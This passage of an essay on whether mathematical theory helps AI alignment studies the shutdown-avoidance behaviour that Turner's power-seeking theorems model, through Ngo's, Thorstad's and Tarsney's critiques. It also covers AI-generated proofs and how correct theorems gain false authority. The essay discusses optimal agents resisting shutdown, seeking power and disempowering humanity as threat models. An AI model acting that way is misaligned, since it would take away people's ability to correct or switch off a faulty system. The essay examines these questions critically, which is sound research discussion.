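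The two percentages may never be tested, because both assume that the research reaches maturity, and MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in 2024, long before that point.

### The elegance trap

Dewey was estimating the value of a whole programme, but a researcher usually has to decide whether to prove one more theorem. A programme can be valuable even when its next theorem isn't, because the first results may be worth far more than the tenth. In *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, Dmitry Vaintrob writes that theorists whose early results were promising, or influenced the field in a useful way, tend to fall into "elegance traps". They keep extending their one big programme to greater depth or generality, far beyond the point where it stops producing exciting ideas or applications.

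People in the trap don't notice it, because they can still point to new ideas and to uses for them. In Vaintrob's description, only people inside the programme find the new ideas useful, and the applications are additions that don't really belong to the theory, although its supporters have persuaded themselves that they do. One can test an application by asking whether anyone would do anything differently without the theory. The 2025 debate theorem passes, since it led to a new way to reward the debaters. The off-switch paper that gave designers a reason to avoid learning methods with no measure of uncertainty also passes. Another variation on the off-switch game that led to the same advice would fail, because designers would already have that advice.

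A researcher can start with a good definition and still carry on with it for too long. Shimi warns about a different mistake, which is choosing a definition for its elegance.

Vaintrob is just as critical of people who reject theory altogether. He has seen them dismiss even mild new ideas that obviously improve known techniques. He also cites scientists who followed their sense of elegance for a long time before others understood or applied their ideas, including Georg Cantor and the physicist Paul Dirac. They might have looked trapped from the outside. He adds that their breakthroughs could have come sooner if they had worked harder to test and explain their ideas. A theorist can do this without knowing whether she is in a trap.

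### How often elegant mathematics finds a use

Cantor and Dirac are famous because they succeeded, so their cases tell us little about how often elegant mathematics finds an application. Vaintrob quotes G. H. Hardy's statement that real mathematics is "almost wholly 'useless'". If most elegant mathematics never finds an application, we should start by assuming that a new alignment theorem won't either. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant said that theory had hardly affected the development of deep learning in more than twenty years. The one exception they gave was muP, a mathematically derived way of choosing training settings so that they carry over from small networks to large ones.

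One reply is that most experiments are forgotten too, often because the system they tested is soon out of date. Research should be judged by the average value of a piece of work, and a few great successes can account for most of that value. Hardy's own field, number theory, now protects much of the world's communication, partly because numbers like the *x* in the debate example are so hard to factor. Soares makes a similar case with Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, whose basic theory turned out to be useful to AI.

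The rate of rare successes is hard to estimate from a short record. Suppose that one alignment theorem in fifty is extremely useful. Ten papers, the number MIRI produced in those fifteen months, would include no such success about 82% of the time, and fifty would include none about 36% of the time. A small field with no successes so far therefore looks much the same whether its chances are one in fifty or zero. So it would be hasty to dismiss theorists' work, but someone could defend a hopeless programme equally well by saying that rare successes count for a lot. Anyone who makes this argument needs an independent reason to think the chance is one in fifty, such as a clear account of how a particular theorem would affect what people build.

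The mathematicians Hardy wrote about were not trying to be useful. A theorem chosen because it bears on a design decision should have a better chance of being useful than one chosen for its beauty, though nobody has measured the difference.

### What changes when AI systems write proofs

All these comparisons assume that proofs are hard to produce, which began to change in 2026. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, and the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in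 mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

The model produced a family of results for about one problem in eleven. If each failure used as much computing as a success, then each success took about 32 hours once the failures are counted. That is still very little compared with two months of a mathematician's time. But a theorist can't easily tell in advance whether the model will succeed on her problem, because, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out, OpenAI has not released data about which problems the model failed to solve.

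#### Checking and understanding the proofs

OpenAI warned that some of the results might contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers used. The company also revised 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. At first, 127 of the 372 results had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) later gave the share as about 42%. It also reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the proofs not checked in Lean. Many of the papers are over 100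 pages long, so for these most of the effort now goes into checking a proof rather than finding it.

A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Peter Woit complains in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians get credit for solving problems, which is only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited the difference.

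Whether a proof needs to be readable depends on why an alignment researcher wants the theorem. If she wants a guarantee about a training method, a verified proof is enough, even if it is unreadable. Such a proof would also have been enough to establish that logical inductors exist. But the insight that traders' orders must change continuously with the price came from understanding how prices and orders could fail to settle, and an unreadable proof might have hidden that insight.

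#### The cost of finding the right statement

OpenAI's model worked mostly on long-standing problems that mathematicians had already stated exactly. Alignment researchers usually start with a worry, and turning it into a mathematical statement may take longer than proving the statement. Lean doesn't help with that step, because it can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions describe the right situation. It would have accepted the off-switch theorem without flagging that the game treats shutdown and refusal as the same thing.

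Yudhister Kumar argued in May 2026 that safety researchers should nevertheless take advantage of proofs becoming easier to produce. He expected that by early 2027 an AI system would prove almost any well-specified statement more efficiently than nearly all human experts. He also thought AI was improving faster at mathematics than at automating AI research. If so, there will be a period when people's ability to rigorously verify and understand AI systems grows faster than the systems' capabilities. Kumar thought almost nobody was preparing for this period by building tools that could use more than $100 million of computing to produce mathematics relevant to safety. He said one of the main things missing was ways to produce exact specifications.

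Some people who replied thought he was still underrating that shortage. One said there are currently almost no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. Another argued that alignment needs better concepts more than additional guarantees, and that an AI could be superhuman at proving statements without being good at inventing concepts.

Kumar answered that when proofs are easier to produce, concepts also become easier to develop, because researchers can quickly test what a definition implies. This seems plausible for a field that already has candidate definitions. With a fast prover, researchers working on logical induction could have tried many combinations of the properties they wanted and discarded the impossible ones in days. Kumar accepted that some questions are still too far from a mathematical form for this to help yet.

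Reports from people doing such research are less optimistic. In the thread on AI for agent foundations, a researcher who works with David Lorell wrote that Lorell tries to hand something to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful as a better search engine, for finding known facts relevant to the problem. They could occasionally complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were almost always useless, producing text that sounded relevant but made no sense. Someone asked whether the newest models were any different. According to one reply there was no significant difference, and according to another it was too early to tell. These researchers did not have access to the model behind OpenAI's October release, so their reports may already be out of date. But the reports suggest that AI has so far saved these theorists more time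 on proofs than on finding something worth proving.

The same researcher reported that AI had dramatically sped up their coding and could usually produce a simple empirical test that did what they had asked. A month spent on a theorem therefore displaces more experiments than it used to. Faster proving favours theory only if the speedup is large enough to make up for this.

### A break-even calculation

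The following example uses invented figures. A researcher needs four months to formulate a theorem and two to prove it. If the theorem transfers to real AI systems, meaning its conclusion holds for them well enough to be useful, it is worth 10 units of risk reduction. Whether or not it transfers, it has a 0.5 chance of adding 1 unit of clarity and a 0.1 chance of doing 3 units of harm because people read too much into it. The work she would otherwise do would yield 1 unit every six months.

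If *t* is the probability that the theorem transfers, its expected value is 10*t* + 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 3, or 10*t* + 0.2. In the same six months she could have produced 1 unit by other means, so the theorem is worth her time if *t* is at least 0.08.

The table shows how this threshold moves as AI speeds up different parts of the work.

| What changes | Months for the theorem | Units from other work in that time | Lowest *t* that justifies the theorem |
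|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Proving takes a quarter of the time | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| Proving takes no time | 4 | 0.67 | 0.047 |
| Proving takes a quarter of the time, and other work is twice as fast | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| The same, and formulating is also twice as fast | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.063 |

Even if proving the theorem took no time, the threshold for its chance of transferring would fall only to 0.047, because she would still need four months to formulate it. If AI also doubles the speed of her other work, the theorem needs a better chance of transferring than it did before AI could prove anything. The theorem becomes easier to justify again only when AI helps her find the right statement.

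The threshold also depends on what else she could do. If her other work would yield only half a unit in six months, as it might for the logician who is a mediocre experimenter, the threshold falls from the original 0.08 to 0.03. If instead only the chance of harm changes, from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.08 to 0.14, so how people will read the theorem can matter as much as how long it takes to prove.

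## How a correct theorem gains false authority

The researcher in the break-even calculation ran a 10% risk that people would read too much into her theorem. The resulting harm is *false authority*, the credence people give an informal claim because a theorem is cited for it, beyond what the theorem supports. Suppose a policy adviser thinks it 30% likely that advanced AI will resist shutdown. She hears that there is a mathematical proof and moves to 70%. If the theorem, read with its assumptions, justifies only 32%, the other 38 points are false authority.

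A correct theorem usually gains false authority in three steps, without anyone having to lie. An author proves the theorem and states its conditions. Someone, often the same author, writes a summary that leaves out some of those conditions. Someone else then cites the summary as proof of the worry that motivated the theorem. The power-seeking theorems are a well-documented case in alignment, largely because their main author later publicly criticised his own work.

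### The theorem in a small case

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. Sceptics replied that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. They revised the paper several times before it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

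A small example shows the main idea. Suppose a system can either shut down or stay on and make tea, count stars or sort books. Its designer assigns the rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 to these four outcomes, one to each. There are 24 ways to do this. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. Any four different numbers would give the same count.

The general theorem is about *Markov decision processes*, which are models with states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They count something as true for "most" reward functions if, whichever one they start with, at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it. Suppose one action leads to a part of the environment that contains a copy of everything the other action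 leads to, and the agent can't reach either part another way. Then for most reward functions, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal. In the small case, making tea is a copy of shutting down because each is a single outcome in which the system remains. Staying on also offers two other outcomes.

*Power* here means roughly the average score an agent could achieve from a given state by acting optimally, taken over many possible reward functions. If every outcome gets a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can expect 1/2, while one that can still choose among three outcomes can expect 3/4, because it takes the best of the three. Staying on therefore counts as "seeking power", even though the calculation doesn't involve other people.

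The agent also has to give weight to future rewards. Suppose that an agent that stays on must spend one step in a waiting room, which has its own random reward, before it can choose. An agent that considers only the next step compares the waiting room with shutdown, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. As the agent gives more weight to later steps, the share of reward functions that favour staying on rises from a half towards three-quarters.

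Keeping options open isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner's blog post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes an environment where one path leads to a dead end and the other lets the agent take another step. If rewards are drawn from a certain distribution and future rewards are suitably discounted, the dead end has about a 91% chance of being optimal. The theorem needs its conditions about copies and rearrangements because of cases like this.

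### What the count tells us about trained systems

The count does not give a 75% probability that a trained system will avoid shutdown. That would require the designer to be equally likely to choose any of the 24 assignments, and the system to find the optimal policy. But a designer who wants an obedient system will look for one of the other six assignments. Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to the policies real systems learn.

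Turner later worried most about the assumption that a trained system pursues its reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour. The finished network may have no representation of reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys. The agent also learned to value collecting keys, and in an environment with plenty of them, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Counting reward functions would not have predicted this. The theorem thus shares two of the off-switch game's gaps: it idealises the agent, and it uses a quantity that stands in for the one people care about.

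The theorem still establishes that if a system brings about the outcome it ranks highest, and we know nothing about its ranking, we should expect it to stay on more often than not when staying on leads to more outcomes. The system needs no human-like survival instinct, which answers the sceptics who thought the worry *had* to rest on projecting human instincts onto machines.

### How the conditions disappeared

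The table follows the claim from the theorem to a sentence that a careless reader might write. The last row is invented.

| Version of the claim | What has gone missing |
|---|---|
| If one action gives access to a copy of what another gives access to, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function make the first action optimal | Nothing important |
| In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power | That "most" refers to rearrangements, and "power" to an average score |
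| Avoiding shutdown is instrumentally convergent in any model of a real-world task that includes a shutdown state | How rewards are distributed, and how much the agent cares about the future |
| Optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could | That the result describes states in a model, with shutdown as a single state |
| Mathematicians have proved that AI will seek power over humans | Everything else, including the word "optimal" |

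The second row comes from Turner and colleagues' 2021 abstract, which is accurate and about as careful as an abstract can be. The third is a sentence from Turner's blog post. A few paragraphs later, he tells readers to be careful about applying the theorem and uses travel to explain why. Driving to the airport is a good first step towards most places on Earth, unless you own a private jet that can take off from where you are. What is useful for most goals depends on what the agent can already do, and people can easily misjudge that in the real world.

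The fourth row comes from the paper's own discussion, where Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say that they are extrapolating, but readers give a conjecture printed next to a theorem some of the theorem's credibility.

It is hard to measure how many readers have reached the last row. Turner clearly thought the third row was misleading enough to warn readers about. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his post and called it beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they already understood that a trained system does not aim at reward.

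### Ngo and Turner on spherical cows

Richard Ngo had told Turner much earlier that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. In a forum exchange, he asked what the optimal policy would be for a human, meaning the best arrangement of neurons for having descendants. A person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Ngo thought this was irrelevant to predicting or changing what actual people do.

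Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. He thought that anyone whose safety proposal fails at the optimum, but is supposed to work before the agent reaches it, should have a good explanation. Ngo pointed out that the convergence proofs mostly cover small problems where the algorithm can store a separate value for every state, and hardly any hold for neural networks. He also denied that researchers have to understand the optimum first. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft, but could still say confidently that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it, would not take over the world.

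Turner then compared his theorems to a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere. Someone who starts with a sphere and then asks which differences from a real cow matter is better off than someone who refuses to model cows at all. This is probably the most common defence of idealised models, and it is often right. Engineers can use frictionless planes and perfectly rigid beams because they know how to correct for friction and bending.

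Ngo replied that being simplified doesn't make a model useful. Some models, such as behaviourism, leave people understanding a phenomenon less well than before. He compared an optimal policy for a small problem to a cheat sheet, because it lists the right move for every situation. Such a list resembles skill in very simple cases, but people need skill when they can't have the list. He extended the joke about the cow by saying that Turner could make it a sphere only by giving it infinite weight, so what looked like a cow rolling downhill was really swallowing spacetime. Adding realistic details to that model would not bring it closer to a cow.

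Turner and Ngo disagreed about whether small corrections to the model were enough to make it describe real systems. Turner thought they were, at least for shutdown. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he knew Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. In the same way, he argued, even people can see that most goals are easier to achieve if you stay switched on, so a very capable system would see it too, whether or not it was optimal. That is a good reply to the objection that no real system is optimal, but Ngo also objected that the goals a system learns may differ greatly from the reward functions used to train it. Training might, for instance, tend to produce systems that follow rules rather than pursue outcomes. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration but remained highly sceptical that his theory made people reason worse.

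He later added to the thread that Ngo had been "very right", that he himself had been very wrong to disagree, and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less impactful. He didn't withdraw the mathematics, and he still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for a system that plans internally and ranks the outcomes it can represent. But he no longer reads them as results about optimal policies for a reward function that people specify.

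### The sequel: from optimal to retargetable

By then Turner had found that the proof depended less on optimality than he had thought. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

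In the small case, the system shuts down under six of the assignments. In each of these, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for tea, stars or books makes the system stay on. Each of the six therefore leads to three assignments in which the system stays on, and these 18 are all different. The argument requires only that the system's choice follows the rewards when they move, not that it chooses the best outcome. The next table applies several ways of choosing to the same 24 assignments of 10, 5, 3 and 0.

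| How the system chooses an outcome | How often it stays on |
|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 18 of 24 assignments |
| Takes the lowest reward | 18 of 24 assignments |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 | 75% on average |
| Picks any outcome at random | 75% in every assignment |
| Always shuts down | Never |

The third system is a *satisficer*, which accepts any outcome that is good enough. Some people had hoped such systems would be safer than maximisers, and these counts are a reason for doubt. The last system isn't retargetable, because changing the rewards doesn't affect it. A system that imitates people isn't retargetable by rewards either. Current chatbots learn first by predicting human text and then by reinforcement learning, so the new theorem seems to fit the second stage better than the first.

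Turner and Tadepalli also applied their condition to learning. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can begin by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. They considered a simple algorithm that tries the five moves, estimates the reward for each and settles on the one with the highest estimate. They proved that for every arrangement of rewards that leads the algorithm to learn "down", at least four lead it to learn another move.

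In the same example, the result depends on what one rearranges. Suppose every first move except "down" kills the player. Most arrangements of rewards over first moves make the algorithm choose a fatal one, while most arrangements over where the player ends up later make it optimal to climb down and survive. Applying the theorem to a real training process requires knowing which kind of change the process responds to, and over which outcomes.

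Turner thinks the sequel is the better paper for explaining these concerns to machine-learning researchers and at least has a chance of applying to realistic systems. He and Tadepalli suggest that advanced training will produce systems that pursue goals of their own, and that different rewards will produce different goals, but they label this as speculation. The sequel removes the assumption of optimality, but only experiments can provide the evidence it still needs about how rewards shape goals.

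### Thorstad's objections

The sequel also leaves open how "most settings" relates to the settings people actually choose. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised this point and several others. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) sets out five challenges to the theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) returns to the subject. Thorstad accepts the proofs but denies that they strongly support the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity.

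Thorstad's first objection is that showing a thing is useful for many goals doesn't establish that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about the law. A system that puts itself in a better position to save the whales is also seeking power in Turner's sense. One can reply that resistance to shutdown is worrying enough by itself, since people rely on being able to turn off a faulty system. But that is a more modest worry than the one people cite the theorems to support.

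In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the system counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of everything outside, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. In the small case, if shutdown leads to a choice of nine dreams instead of one blank state, nine of the twelve outcomes are in Dreamland, so entering is optimal for 75% of assignments. Either designers can solve the problem by building Dreamland, or a sensible system will treat all the dreams as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do.

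The example depends on the system having to choose at once. If it can enter Dreamland whenever it likes, staying outside keeps all twelve outcomes available, and a patient system loses nothing by waiting. Real shutdown is often like this, since a system that is on today can still be off tomorrow. This supports some of the intuition behind the theorem, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's main point that the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. The theorem doesn't specify how to do that.

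Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob, blackmail or murder her, which he values at −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those values, 18 make a crime the best choice. These are the same numbers as in the shutdown case, yet nobody would conclude that he is 75% likely to commit a crime, or even that he was lucky to turn out well. His upbringing didn't give him values at random, and he thinks a capable system that learned from reasonably good data wouldn't get its values at random either.

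A critic could reply that Thorstad's upbringing worked, but nobody knows how reliably AI training will. In his 2021 discussion of retargetability, Turner listed knowing a lot about the objective as one way to escape the theorems. He called it risky because much of the alignment problem is that people can't foresee what follows from an objective they specify. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will misunderstand people so badly. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sensible reasons. This shows that it understood the moral question, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do over a long task with tools and nobody watching. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. Both sides are now arguing about training, which the original theorem doesn't cover.

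Thorstad raises similar objections to an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their model, an AI assigns a weight to each region of the universe and can use up resources in one region to improve another. If the region where people live has weight 1 and another has weight 3, the AI gains by stripping the human region. Thorstad observes that designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that the AI would still rearrange the region to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match what people want. Thorstad thinks that this is a separate claim about the complexity of human preferences, and that the theorem doesn't support it.

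### How much of the claim survives

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the idea, partly in response to Thorstad's 2024 paper. He drops the rewards at each step and considers an agent that cares only about final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a larger set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes). He proves that, on several definitions of "larger", an agent with randomly chosen preferences is more likely to pick the more powerful position than the less powerful one.

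He also proves that many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes will rule out the bad one, because that guarantees an outcome it likes, while raising a good one gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise that one, because this gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Nobody can predict which kind of power an agent will prefer without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

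The prediction is strongest when absolute power is available, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do no better, whatever its preferences. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument deserves more attention if some AI may get a good chance of near-total control, and much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power takes resources and is dangerous. An agent can even have absolute power without disempowering anyone else. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggests, all four have absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains "a non-trivial grain of truth", but he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

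Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but he doubts the standard argument for expecting this of advanced AI. That argument is a second case of over-reading. People cite *coherence theorems* to claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, so training will weed such agents out. The theorems usually assume that the agent can compare any two options. Suppose a woman can't decide between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and a $10 surcharge on Rome doesn't settle it. She might swap Rome for Oslo and then Oslo for Rome with the surcharge, and end up $10 poorer for nothing. But as Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023, she can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down, and she can follow that rule without the complete preferences that expected utility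 requires. The mathematics is correct here too, but people cite it for a claim about all capable agents that no theorem establishes.

### Why mathematics impresses readers

Some experimental evidence suggests that people discount a theorem less readily than an essay, which makes a missing condition more harmful. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. He asked them to judge the quality of the research in two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. He had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, with an equation that made no sense in context. Participants tended to give a higher rating to whichever abstract contained the equation.

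Eriksson did not find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. If his result carries over to alignment, machine-learning researchers are fairly unlikely to overrate a theorem, and people without technical training, including many policymakers, are the most likely to. But a single online study with two abstracts is weak evidence for this. Eriksson also tested meaningless mathematics, whereas the power-seeking theorems are meaningful and relevant. Readers have good reason to give a relevant theorem some weight, and the experiment doesn't measure how much is too much.

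Technical training doesn't completely protect people from giving a theorem too much authority. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticise "mathiness", a word they take from the economist Paul Romer and use for mathematics that obscures or impresses where it should clarify. Their examples include one of Steinhardt's own papers and the paper that introduced Adam, a very popular method for training neural networks. The Adam paper includes a theorem that the method converges on *convex* problems, which have a single valley to descend into. Training a neural network isn't a problem of that shape, and other researchers later found a mistake in the proof. Adam was popular because it worked, so the theorem mainly made the paper look more rigorous.

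The power-seeking papers are a milder case, because the theorems are their main content and the proofs hold up. But Lipton and Steinhardt also warn against technical terms whose everyday meaning suggests more than the definition contains, and "power" is a clear example. It is defined as an average score over reward functions, which sounds harmless, but the word suggests power over humanity. Turner wrote POWER in capitals to mark the technical concept, but capitals can't be heard in conversation, and the paper's title uses the ordinary word.

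### Why the error was findable

People who defend formal work can point out that informal arguments had made the same leap before any theorem had misled anyone. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad separates the two claims and shows that the second doesn't follow from the first. He also lists later papers that define instrumental convergence as the first claim alone.

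The theorem then gave critics something definite to attack. Ngo could object to the word "optimal" because Turner had committed himself to it. Thorstad could construct Dreamland because the model represents shutdown as a single state, a detail an essay would not have had to specify. Turner and Tadepalli could examine the proof and discover that it required retargetability rather than optimality.

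This defence has limits. Ngo's objection was about which phenomenon the model described, so even a full check of the proof would not have revealed it. Turner heard the objection directly from a well-informed critic and still rejected it at first. Explicit assumptions let people who read them find the error, but false authority mostly affects people who don't read them and can't tell a theorem that specialists have judged inadequate from one they trust.

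### Reporting that limits the harm

Turner's corrections are a good model, partly because he put the most important one, from 2023, above the first paragraph of his post. There he identifies the problem, an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training, and refers readers to a later essay and to the sequel. In an earlier note, from July 2021, he says that a condition in the post is out of date because the theorems no longer need it. He left the original text in place, so readers can see what he used to claim.

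He also added warnings to the papers. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely, and that training a system on a reward doesn't ensure that it will pursue that reward in new situations. In a footnote to a revised version of the first paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, he acknowledges that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. He adds that this assumption is sometimes roughly true, as for a chess program rewarded only for winning, and sometimes not.

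Far fewer people read a footnote than a title or an abstract, and someone who learned the result from a third party won't see a footnote or a note on a blog. Authors can do more when they first write the paper, by putting the most important condition in the one sentence that others will repeat and keeping conjectures in a separate section. A counterexample such as Turner's 91% case also helps, because a reader who remembers it can't believe the unconditional version. A dull name for the technical concept helps too. Fewer readers would have assumed they already knew what the concept meant if it had been called "average achievable score" instead of "power", though the paper would also have attracted fewer readers.

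Those who cite a theorem can help by including its main assumption in the same sentence. The claim "Turner and colleagues proved that AI will avoid shutdown" is false. An accurate version is "Turner and colleagues proved that, in models where shutdown is a single state, most rearrangements of the rewards make it optimal for a patient agent to stay on." A policy adviser who reads this version will at least know to ask who chooses the rewards.

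## Where agent-foundations and empirical researchers disagree

Ngo and Turner accepted the same proofs about power-seeking but disagreed about whether trained agents resemble ideal ones. Agent-foundations and empirical researchers likewise usually agree about the mathematics and disagree about four premises: that agency has a compact mathematical theory, that nobody can extrapolate from experiments without a theory, that people will get very few attempts at aligning a powerful system, and that a theorist can make progress without running experiments. Theorists tend to accept these premises and experimenters tend to reject them, but many people accept only some.

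### Whether agency is more like momentum or fitness

According to the wiki entry *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 to describe a mindset he did not share. He compared momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is like momentum, and so expects an ideal decision theory or a simple framework that covers both human and machine minds. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, because human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copy anyone has built.

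The difference came up when Ngo was discussing ethics with a friend, who said that nobody can accept a contradiction in their moral preferences, any more than they can accept that 51 is prime. In a much larger brain, the friend thought, such a contradiction would break the thinking process. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be a loose collection of parts, as people are. Theorems about perfectly coherent agents describe where intelligence is heading if the friend is right, but they may describe nothing anyone will ever build if Ngo is. Ngo later said they disagreed about how much people can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the systems they worry about.

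One critic answered Ngo with a story about two groups of astronomers. Group A assumes that planets move in circles, because a circle is the simplest shape, while Group B expects no simple rule. Group A is wrong, but its successors discover the real laws, while Group B has no reason to keep looking. Ngo replied that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalise, and that astronomers can only observe planets, not experiment on them. He argued that if the groups were sociologists studying happiness, or investors studying start-ups, Group B could make progress by trying things, while Group A might spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

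Altair's preferred comparison is the theory of computation. In *Agent foundations*, he guesses that Archimedes could not have worked it out, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have done it without knowing anything about transistors. But an anonymous critic, in the discussion of *Agent foundations*, suspects that computation is a one-off, an intuitive idea that happened to have a neat definition when most don't. Anyone who chooses it as the comparison is assuming that agency will have a neat definition too.

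Altair's history may also be wrong. He wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. One commenter had the impression that Turing's practical work on computers instead grew out of his theory. Another recalled from a biography that Turing developed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair said he wasn't very confident in his version. If the commenters are right, Turing's example shows that a theory can come before the machines it describes, but not that people can get such a theory by setting out to prevent a danger.

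Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, thought the theory of agents might look more like the study of complex systems. His example was Kleiber's law, a regular relationship between an animal's weight and the energy it uses. Geoffrey West and others later derived the law from the way networks such as blood vessels supply a body. Biology has some compact mathematics, but in this case somebody had to notice a pattern in measurements before anyone could explain it. If agency is like this, theorists will need experimenters to find unexpected patterns for them to explain.

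Ngo has changed sides. In 2025 he wrote, under Altair's post, that his position had shifted dramatically over several years and that he now held something very close to what he had called rationality realism. He wants people to treat sociology and ethics much more as they treat physics, which removes the contrast his reply about the planets depended on. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, commenting on Resolution, he adds that he thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical alignment work, and vice versa. This form of realism relies heavily on data, though more from human societies than from trained networks. At least one other researcher has moved the opposite way, and now takes seriously the idea that human preferences exist only inside a model of a person that is itself a useful fiction.

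The premise that agency has a neat theory may matter less to this disagreement than either side supposes. *Something like realism about rationality* records that people can't agree on what the disagreement is about. One critic of Ngo's essay wrote that becoming strongly anti-realist about rationality would hardly change their view of MIRI-style research. That is plausible for many narrow theorems. For example, Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed errors is about a penalty in a training method, and it would hold whether or not the premise is true. The premise matters most for a theorem whose only use is as part of a general theory of agents, because the theorem is useless if no such theory exists.

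### Whether experiments extrapolate without theory

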